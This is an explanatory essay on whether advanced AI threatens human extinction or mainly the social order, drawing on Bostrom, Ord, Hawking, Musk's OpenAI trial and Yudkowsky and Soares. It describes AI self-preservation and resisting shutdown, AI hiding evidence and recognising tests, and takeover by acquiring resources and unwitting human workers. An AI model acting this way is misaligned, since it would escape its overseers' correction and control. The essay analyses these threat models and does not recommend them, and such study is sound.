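# Does advanced AI threaten the human species, or mainly the social and political order?

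## What it means to threaten the species or the social order

People who consider artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous disagree about what it threatens. Some fear for the human species because they think AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone, a possibility that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk helped make famous. Others expect humanity to survive but fear for the social and political order, meaning the institutions, laws, shared knowledge and balance of power through which people govern themselves. They think the more likely disaster is that a handful of people will hold the power that voters, courts and governments now share.

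Someone can want strict regulation of AI and still find extinction far-fetched, while someone else can put the chance of extinction at a few per cent and think that nothing matters more. They differ partly over facts, such as how capable AI systems will become and how well societies would withstand them, and partly over values, such as how much worse extinction would be than a permanent dictatorship. Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, because people use "existential risk", "catastrophe" and "doom" for anything from the loss of democracy to the death of everyone, often without saying which they mean.

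In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users want, and misalignment is any gap between what the systems pursue and what those people want. Fears of extinction usually concern a misaligned superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord traces the danger to an AI system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with human flourishing, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

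### Five outcomes, roughly in order of severity

Damaged institutions are at the mild end of the range. Courts, elections, newspapers or public agencies work worse than they did, but people can still repair them. This damage is mild only compared with the worse outcomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper on how AI could cause large-scale harm, gives severe disruption of the global social and political order as an example of a catastrophe, alongside several million deaths.

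Lasting tyranny is worse, because people living under it cannot remove their rulers. AI could make such a regime easier to set up. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize power by using AI systems in place of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation they would otherwise need.

Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of states, economies and infrastructure, with many survivors and possible recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. Societies might live in reduced conditions for centuries and still rebuild, and they could recover without restoring today's institutions.

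In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but can never again decide their collective future. They might be numerous and prosperous, and parliaments might still meet, but they would have no real influence over what AI systems do. Sienicki and Sienicki require both that humanity lose its influence and that it lose every realistic means of regaining it, because handing tasks to machines is not disempowerment if people can take the tasks back. Permanent tyranny comes close to this condition, since nearly everyone loses their say, but some humans still decide humanity's future.

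Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, though it would lead to extinction if the survivors could not have children. It is therefore much harder to argue that AI could cause extinction than that it could cause social collapse. People live all over the world, and some depend far less than others on power grids and supply chains. An AI system that could wreck every government would still need another way to reach everyone who was left.

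The order of severity is only rough. Instead of a single scale of damage, Sienicki and Sienicki use three separate questions about any future: whether humans are alive, whether they have a working civilisation, and whether they have a meaningful say in its direction. A large and healthy population could lack only that say, while the survivors of an enormous death toll could eventually have all three.

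### Why "existential" does not mean "extinction"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its standard meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Having a car stolen is a personal and endurable risk, for example, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, and Bostrom defined it as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

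The second half of that sentence covers many futures in which people survive. Of Bostrom's four categories, only "bangs" involve sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a far more advanced stage that would follow the present one. In a "shriek", that stage arrives but achieves only a small part of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper", it arrives but slowly loses the things that people value.

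Under this scheme, a repressive regime is an existential risk only if it is permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He did include a repressive world government that nobody could ever overthrow, and one of his examples is a government formed by a small group in control of the first superintelligence. The founding paper on existential risk therefore already covered AI-backed dictatorship in 2002.

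Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworked the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishing premature extinction, permanent stagnation, a "flawed realization" of humanity's prospects, and the later ruin of prospects that had once been good. He complained that most discussion had looked only at extinction, and he called the other three failures comparably serious. His test is lost potential, which has some odd results. If technological progress levelled off for good not far above where it is now, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone were contented. But because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, *Homo sapiens* could disappear by turning itself into something else without any catastrophe.

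Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a simpler but equally broad definition of an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". His estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years covers all three, so it is a mistake to quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone. The mistake may be large, because the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks permanent dystopia makes up a bigger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks.

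Even specialists can blur the difference between "existential risk" and "extinction risk." *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review published by Cambridge, acknowledges that existential risk includes collapse and dystopia, but uses the two terms interchangeably. That is harmless in a review about extinction, but a reader who sees "existential risk" elsewhere can't tell which meaning is intended.

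Under these definitions, the two camps are closer than they sound. Someone who fears a permanent AI-backed dictatorship is worried about the social order, but also about what Bostrom and Ord would call an existential risk. Bostrom noted in 2013 that a civilisation would probably be rebuilt even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery would fail. The same applies to a permanent dictatorship, because even a regime that has lasted fifty years may not last for ever.

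### Causes are a separate matter

These outcomes are defined by what people would lose, not how they would lose it. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), reported that experts worry about two broad paths: people turning very powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Other researchers add a third path, accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover.

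Runaway AI and human misuse could each cause either extinction or a change in the social order, such as dictatorship. Bostrom's 2002 paper illustrates this for runaway AI by listing the same technical error, a badly programmed superintelligence, twice. Among the "bangs," people ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Among the "shrieks," it takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given, but the world goes on. The table gives one example of each pairing of cause and outcome.

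| Cause | Humans survive | Humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems act on their own | A misaligned superintelligence takes over and keeps people alive without any say | A misaligned superintelligence uses up what people need to live |
| People use AI | A small group rules the world through the first superintelligence | Someone releases a lethal virus designed with AI's help |
| Many harms add up | Institutions hand over decisions until nobody can take them back | Weakened states fail to contain a war or pandemic that kills everyone |

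Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It falls between the causes and the outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "strict" loss of control, which does the maximum damage and is impossible to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which covers less extreme cases. Its main example of the strict kind is human extinction. The paper also quotes the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". It observes that this definition, read literally, fits a world in which nobody is left to regain control.

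Separating cause from outcome also shows how much an argument that AI threatens human extinction has to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical chain of steps: a dangerous process begins, has real-world effects, spreads, and defeats attempts to stop it; a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows; and humanity then fails to survive or recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. For instance, an experiment in which an AI system resists shutdown is evidence about whether people could intervene, but not about whether scattered populations would survive.

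Their arithmetic for the whole is short. Let *p* be the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale, and *Q* the probability that, given the catastrophe, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then

existential risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + the probability of an existential outcome without any such catastrophe.

If *p* were 10 per cent and *Q* were 90 per cent, the first term would be 1 per cent. The last term, which is easy to forget, covers gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a single day that anyone would call a disaster.

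### One set of beliefs, three values of p(doom)

People in the field often combine these outcomes into one number, p(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios observed that some of them mean human extinction by "doom", while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The definition they choose can affect their estimate more than differences in what they believe about AI.

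Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 2 per cent, permanent disempowerment by AI without extinction 10 per cent, and a lasting AI-backed dictatorship 15 per cent, and treats these outcomes as mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. If "doom" means only extinction, this person's p(doom) is 2 per cent. If it also includes permanent disempowerment, the figure is 2 + 10 = 12 per cent. If it includes the dictatorship as well, the figure is 2 + 10 + 15 = 27 per cent. A newspaper could describe the same person as a sceptic or an alarmist and quote a correct figure in either case.

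Bostrom's and Ord's definitions do not settle which figure to use, because the answer depends on whether the dictatorship is "lasting". The total is 27 per cent if the dictatorship could never end, since it would then count as existential, and 12 per cent if it fell after thirty years. Adding the figures also assumes that the outcomes are mutually exclusive. If half of the extinction risk, one percentage point, came at the end of a lasting dictatorship and the person had counted that point under both headings, the total would be 26 per cent.

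Matching p(doom) figures can be as misleading as differing ones. Two people might both answer 12 per cent, one meaning extinction alone and the other including outcomes that people survive, with extinction at 2 per cent. Their estimates of the chance that everyone dies would then differ sixfold.

Published estimates of AI risk can be hard to compare because they don't always refer to the same outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", a remark Axios repeated in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's phrase specifies neither an event nor a deadline,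 so nobody can tell from the two numbers which man is more worried about extinction.

### "Similarly bad" to what?

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI systems, joined Hubinger's warning in September 2026. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Two days after the warnings began, Sebastian Benthall (2026) asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* which outcomes are similarly bad. Benthall, who builds software for modelling how people, firms, states and AI systems interact, supports AI regulation but objected that a warning about the end of humanity should be precise.

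Benthall borrowed a formula from risk analysis, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the exposure (the value of what could be lost) and the vulnerability of that exposure to the hazard. In the story of an AI-designed virus, the exposure is all present and future human lives, and the immediate hazard is the virus. AI matters because it makes the virus cheaper or more likely, so Benthall wondered why the alarm did not extend to public health. He also considered a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had told the BBC that anyone curious about not being the apex intelligence should ask a chicken. Hinton was describing domination by AI, in which people stand to lose their place in charge. Benthall pointed out that this is a different exposure and requires its own evidence, including the history of how some humans have dominated others.

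Bostrom's 2013 paper offers an answer to Benthall's question. In it, Bostrom argues that stagnation, a flawed future and later ruin are comparable to extinction because each would mean losing about as much of the future. But that answer depends on giving the distant future great moral weight, which many people do not, and Marks's phrase did not refer to that view. The parenthesis could cover an AI takeover that leaves everyone alive, a dictatorship that never ends, or a collapse with no recovery. These would require quite different precautions.

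## What Hawking and Musk warned of

Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk both warned that AI could end the human race, Hawking to the BBC in 2014 and Musk in a California courtroom in 2026. Most people know them for that warning, but they also talked about civilisation and about who would own and control the machines, usually without saying which loss they had in mind. Hawking warned about inequality and oppression almost as often as about the end of the species.

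### Hawking's warnings, 2014 to 2017

In May 2014 Hawking published an article on the risks of AI in The Independent with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. Further ahead, they knew of no physical law that would stop machines from out-thinking people, and they imagined AI outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that nobody could understand. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

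That sentence presents the two sides of the present debate as stages of one process rather than as rival theories. Hawking and his co-authors complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that the world was treating AI in roughly that way.

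Hawking gave his famous warning that December, in the interview behind the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The BBC had asked Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, about a new version of his communication system, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that primitive AI had proved very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It would redesign itself ever faster, he said, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". A species can be superseded without dying out, so his explanation supports something closer to permanent disempowerment than to the "end" of the human race.

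In January 2015, Hawking and Musk signed an open letter on AI, along with many scientists. It called for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. Someone worried only about unreliable software could have signed the letter.

Hawking gave his fullest account in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A lecturer complained that the media presented Hawking and Musk as believers in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that journalists often misrepresented people's views, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He refused to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and told readers to distrust anyone who was sure that it would, or would not, happen in their lifetime. He wanted research to start early because it might take decades.

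A year later, Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He listed autonomous weapons, economic disruption and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and added that AI might one day develop a will that conflicts with ours. He said that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, but that it "could also be the last". The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* summarised this as a warning about "the end of human civilisation as we know it". In The Conversation, a critic of the speech took it to mean that AI "could spell the end for humanity". The transcript contains neither phrase, and Hawking did not say whether he meant the collapse of civilisation or human extinction.

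In 2017, the year before he died, Hawking continued to mix warnings about the human species with warnings about society. In March he told The Times that technology combined with human aggression could threaten the human race, as Abramson (2017) reported in *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'*. That autumn he told *Wired* that AI "may replace humans altogether" as a new form of life. In another part of the interview, also quoted by Slashdot, he worried about big corporations' control over information and compared it to the Soviet press. At a technology conference in Lisbon that November, he said that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization" and could "destroy us", according to UPI (2017). He called on the European Union and other authorities to legislate.

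### The argument for extinction, step by step

Hawking never set out his reasoning in one place, but his answers from 2014 to 2016 fit together into an argument with five premises.

1. Computers can in principle match human intelligence and exceed it, because there is no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve.
2. At some point an AI system will be better than people at designing AI. It can then improve itself without help, until it may exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails.
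3. Humans change by biological evolution, which is far too slow to keep up.
4. An extremely intelligent system will probably try to survive and acquire resources, whatever its goal, because both make it likelier to reach that goal. Hawking credited this point to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.
5. When its goals conflict with ours, the more competent side prevails, and it needs no malice to do so.

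Hawking illustrated the last premise with an anthill. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but if their anthill is in the area to be flooded, the ants drown. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

The premises are not equally strong. The second assumes that an AI system gets better at improving itself faster than further improvement gets harder. Otherwise, self-improvement slows down instead of taking off. The third is weak as Hawking stated it, because people compete through tools and organisations rather than by evolving, and in the Cambridge speech he himself looked forward to human minds "amplified by AI". The speed of evolution therefore doesn't settle whether people with AI tools could keep up with an AI system working alone.

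The anthill example shows how a powerful agent could kill whoever is in its way without hating them, but it doesn't show how AI could cause human extinction. A reservoir kills only the ants in one valley, and for humans to go extinct, everyone on Earth would have to be in the way. Hawking hinted at how this could happen when he wrote that humans might have their resources taken away, but he did not say how much an AI system would take or why it would leave nothing. Modern arguments that AI could cause extinction are meant to answer those questions.

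### Hawking's warning about the owners

Another Reddit user asked Hawking about unemployment, and his answer did not involve superintelligence. If machines produce everything people need, he wrote, everyone could live in luxurious leisure as long as the wealth is shared. But most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome, with technology driving ever greater inequality.

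Hawking returned to the subject in The Guardian in December 2016, writing that factory automation had already destroyed many traditional manufacturing jobs. AI, he wrote, was likely to extend the losses "deep into the middle classes", leaving only the most caring, creative or supervisory work. The passage is quoted in domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017).

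This argument assumes much less than the one about extinction. Machines must be able to do most jobs, and their owners must have enough political influence to keep the proceeds, but nobody has to lose control of the machines. Hawking also thought this process had begun, whereas he spoke of extinction only as a possibility. People who cite him only on extinction leave out the danger for which he claimed to have current evidence.

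### Musk, from MIT to the witness stand

Musk's early warnings drew heavily on Nick Bostrom's work. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another post he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed.

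That October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that "we are summoning the demon", a remark reproduced in the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but can't. The comparison is about overconfidence and loss of control, and doesn't specify what harm would follow. Musk also said that, if he had to guess, AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat. When the BBC quoted him alongside Hawking in December, the claim appeared without these qualifications.

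In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and asked them to regulate it before a disaster forced them to. In later interviews he put the chance of AI ending humanity at up to 20 per cent. He has warned about both civilisation and the species, and his other projects suggest that he sees little difference between the two. He told the MIT students that what mattered was a self-sustaining civilisation on Mars, and he has since described his rocket company SpaceX as life insurance "for life as we know it". A Mars colony might preserve humanity through a collapse or a pandemic on Earth, but it would be much less useful against a superintelligence that could also build rockets.

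Musk again warned of extinction on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 and which makes ChatGPT. "It could kill us all," he said of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026). He wanted a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. Hawking had used part of his Reddit session to try to dispel the idea of evil machines that *The Terminator* made popular. Some humans survive and fight back in the film, so a literal "Terminator outcome" would not be extinction.

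Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity by turning towards profit, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes how Musk gave his warning anyway. His expert witness was Russell, Hawking's co-author from 2014. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the judge's earlier ruling excluded only numerical estimates of extinction, but she barred Russell from discussing any catastrophic or extinction event, The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury therefore heard the claim about extinction only from Musk. Russell could still testify about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who became psychotic, and he said that the "winner take all" struggle to build the most advanced AI was itself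 a threat to humanity.

The case ended on 18 May without a finding on AI's dangers or on Musk's accusations. The nine jurors took two hours to conclude that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

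### The first replies, and how they have aged

As a counterpoint to Hawking, the BBC's 2014 report quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot called Cleverbot. Carpenter thought that full AI was a long way off but would come within a few decades, and that people would stay in charge of it for "a decently long time". He did not claim to know whether machines cleverer than people would then help us infinitely, ignore and sideline us, or conceivably destroy us, but he was betting on a good result. Hawking listed the same three possibilities in Lisbon three years later, in almost the same words. The two men seem to have disagreed mainly about how hopeful to be.

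Carpenter's reply has held up well, partly because it was so cautious. People are still in charge in 2026, but twelve years is too short to test the prediction that they would be for "a decently long time".

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was more dismissive. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and thought the effect on jobs deserved more attention. His comparison works only if the danger is remote, and AI has since advanced far too quickly for that to be a safe assumption. It also missed Hawking's point, which was that nobody knew how close the danger was and that the research might take decades.

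Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wanted to replace celebrity opinion with data. In 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 of them answered. None expected it within ten years, about two thirds thought it would take more than 25, and a quarter said never. The ten-year prediction has held up, at least on a strict definition of superintelligence. The prediction that it won't arrive until after 2041 looks much less certain now than it did then. Etzioni asked only about timing, so the answers could not show whether superintelligence would be safe.

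The critic in The Conversation argued in October 2016 that AI had seen no "qualitative breakthroughs". The critic described the program that had just beaten a human expert at the board game Go as a refinement of 1980s technology, and attributed the gains to more data and processing power. That was a reasonable explanation of the gains but a poor guide to the future, because adding more data and processing power continued to produce large advances.

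In the same article, the critic argued that the real dangers of AI are "economic and social", above all permanent unemployment. Hawking had said much the same about jobs, so the two differed only over whether there was a further danger. Even there they were closer than the critic suggested. The critic imagined an AI system in command of the US nuclear arsenal that mistakes a reactor accident for a Soviet attack, decides that the president's order to stand down was given under duress, and ends humanity. The critic blamed this on human incompetence rather than an evil machine, but Hawking did not believe in evil machines either. Both described AI wiping out humanity, though Hawking feared a system that was too good at pursuing the wrong goal and the critic feared one that was bad at its job.

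### What the speakers' fame adds

Hawking worked on gravity and cosmology, not on AI. His training gave him some authority on the first premise, that no physical law keeps machines below the human level, but few of his critics disputed that premise. He had no such authority on how quickly an AI system could improve itself or what it would try to do. The headline of the 2014 article named Hawking, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four people who wrote it.

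Musk helped found two AI companies, so he is better informed than Hawking was about what the laboratories are building. His experience is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people, because nobody has observed one.

Hawking and Musk were passing on an argument that specialists had already made, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, Hawking relied on Omohundro in 2015, and both signed the same letter in between. Their support doesn't make the argument any better or worse, but it did bring it a wider audience. That was useful to researchers who had complained of neglect, though it also meant that millions of people met the argument as a single sentence about the end of the human race.

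### Musk builds what he warns of

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and competes with OpenAI. With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that "despite these risks" Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space".

While cross-examining Musk, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's fears about AI grew stronger whenever somebody else was in control, and that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to run it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that Musk had said people "needed to know he was in charge".

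Musk answered that he had gone into AI to provide a counterweight to Google. He told the court that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and that its co-founder Larry Page did not take the risks seriously. Musk said Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of future digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quoted him as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He said he could have set OpenAI up as a business but chose a non-profit for the public good. He also presented Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a safety project, since people who merged with AI might not be left behind by it. This argument at least addresses Hawking's premise about slow evolution.

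The counterweight argument is coherent, since someone who believes that a dangerous technology is coming whatever he does may reasonably prefer to take part in developing it. But it explains the founding of OpenAI better than that of xAI. Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, which makes it unsafe by his own rule. He was able to avoid explaining further because SpaceX, which had recently acquired xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US rules restrict what a company may say during that period.

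The warning could be true even if Musk is a hypocrite, but his conduct makes his sincerity hard to use as evidence and invites the charge that such warnings serve as marketing. His conduct also shows how fear of one danger can worsen the other. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he did not trust Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the founders did not think any one person should control human-level AI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk then left after losing a struggle for control and started a third competitor.

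## The case that AI could end the human species

Hawking's comparison of people with drowned ants did not explain how much an AI system would take from humanity, or why it would leave nobody alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to explain both in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the strongest version of the argument that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which has worked on aligning superintelligence for about two decades, and Soares is its president. They expect every human being to die if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

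Their argument and its more cautious relatives share five premises.

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Training does not reliably give those systems the goals that their makers intend.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Such systems would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Nobody could reverse the outcome.

Together these lead to a permanent AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. Extinction would require a further step, because those systems might still leave people alive.

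### Past the human level

*The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, defends the first premise with a pattern from the history of computing. Once people find a way to automate a task, computers usually come to do it far better, far faster and on a far larger scale than humans. A reader objected in the comments that this rarely happens "very soon afterwards", and that even the board game Go fits only if you count from when programs could beat a professional. Another commenter conceded that the wording was hyperbolic but defended the narrower point that people wrongly assume skilled humans are near the top of the range of mental ability. The premise needs only the narrower point. Go programs took decades to reach professional standard, then passed the best humans within about two years.

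How quickly AI passes the human level matters for the rest of the argument. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Paul Christiano (2026) describes how the pace could suddenly increase once AI systems do all the work of AI research. They could then start the cycle of self-improvement that Hawking described, unless discoveries get too hard or computing power runs short. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the cycle might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate is several months to several years.

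In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise of superintelligence. He also notes that large language models are only one branch of AI, and that the systems that drive cars or beat people at games have little to do with language models. This is a good reason to doubt that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would stop AI progress as a whole. But it does little to show that superintelligence is impossible, since having several branches gives researchers more than one route to it.

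### Grown, not crafted

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They do not specify its goals directly, and they cannot read from the numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares called AI "grown, not crafted" and compared training to evolution, which shaped early humans to eat what kept them healthy. An observer at the time would have seen people eating sensibly, with perhaps a hint of a sweet tooth when they found honeycomb. The gap between what people liked and what was good for them became obvious only once they were clever enough to create new options. Soares expects the same of AI, whose goals might look right until the system is powerful enough to act on them in ways its makers never tested.

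Christiano traces the danger to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. A system could learn to pursue something that merely correlates with reward, and then have a motive to undermine human control and hide the evidence. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, even when the developers mean well. He limits this claim to "the absence of specific countermeasures", so he leaves more room for hope than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

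The behaviour of today's AI systems is evidence against this case. They mostly do what users ask, and they have stayed helpful while developers made them far more capable and trained them much harder. Soares would reply that we should expect good behaviour from any system with few options. This caution is reasonable, but it can mean that no evidence counts against the premise. If the good behaviour of today's models is not evidence about a superintelligence, neither is the bad behaviour that proponents often cite. It is more consistent to count both, and to give both less weight the more a future system differs from the ones people have tested.

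### Coffee and the off switch

Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, gives the best-known illustration of the third premise. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has no instinct for survival, but it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Money, computing power and influence are also useful, whatever the goal.

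This premise applies better to the AI agents that companies are now building than to the chatbots that made AI popular. Many tasks, such as answering a single question, seem too small to give an AI much use for a power station. But customers also pay for agents that work on long projects and get round obstacles without help, and developers train them to persist in this way.

Russell thinks a different design could avoid the problem. His machine would be uncertain about what people want and would learn it from their behaviour. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would take this as evidence that it was about to do something wrong, which would give it a reason to let them switch it off. This works only while the machine remains uncertain and keeps learning what people want from their choices. Someone would also have to train it to do this, which raises the second premise again.

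### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. A spectator can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The comparison supports their claim that they needn't describe exactly how AI would defeat humanity. It is less helpful for judging whether AI could win from a weak position, because chess players begin with equal pieces, whereas people begin with all the land, factories and armies.

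An AI system would first have to acquire resources of its own. It could steal or earn money, pay people who don't know their employer is a machine, and run many copies of itself at once. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off the latest round of warnings, predicted systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources" (Williamson, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most-cited computer scientists, has lost sleep over the fear that an AI system would engineer a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity, as he said in 2024, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*.

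Critics reply that intelligence cannot replace laboratory work, factories and time, and that the defenders would have AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the defenders' AI would have the same unreliable goals. An AI system could also wait until people had voluntarily given it robots and factories, so the fourth premise does not depend on a surprise attack by a computer that cannot act physically. Yann LeCun, a frequent collaborator of Bengio, calls AI "an amplifier of human intelligence" and considers talk of existential risk ridiculous. That description assumes AI does what its user wants, so LeCun is disputing the second and third premises rather than the fourth.

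Hawking's anthill comparison doesn't explain why an AI that had already defeated humanity would go on to kill everyone. Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is that an industrial system that kept growing for its own purposes would eventually take the land, sunlight and materials people need to live. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Killing people might be easier for the AI than guarding against everything they could build.

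A critic who replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that guarding against humanity would take less than a trillionth of a powerful AI civilisation's resources, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would decide which it did. This is an objection to the claim that AI would kill people, not to the claim that it would take over.

### No second attempt

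Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which must work the first time because nobody can reach it for repairs after launch. Developers can test alignment only on systems too weak to take over, but it has to hold in the first system that could. Results from the weaker systems may not carry over, particularly if a system can tell when it is being tested. Coxon described this ability to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

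The usual answer is that AI improves in steps, so developers will see smaller failures and correct them before a fatal one. Samuel Marks of Anthropic described such a plan in a thread that The Code archived. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align current ones. Errors could shrink if each generation improves on the last, but an undetected error could also pass to later generations, and people would understand less of each step. Marks's colleagues Marina Favaro and Jack Clark have warned that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. They want the industry to build a "brake pedal", as Chris Isidore reported for CNN.

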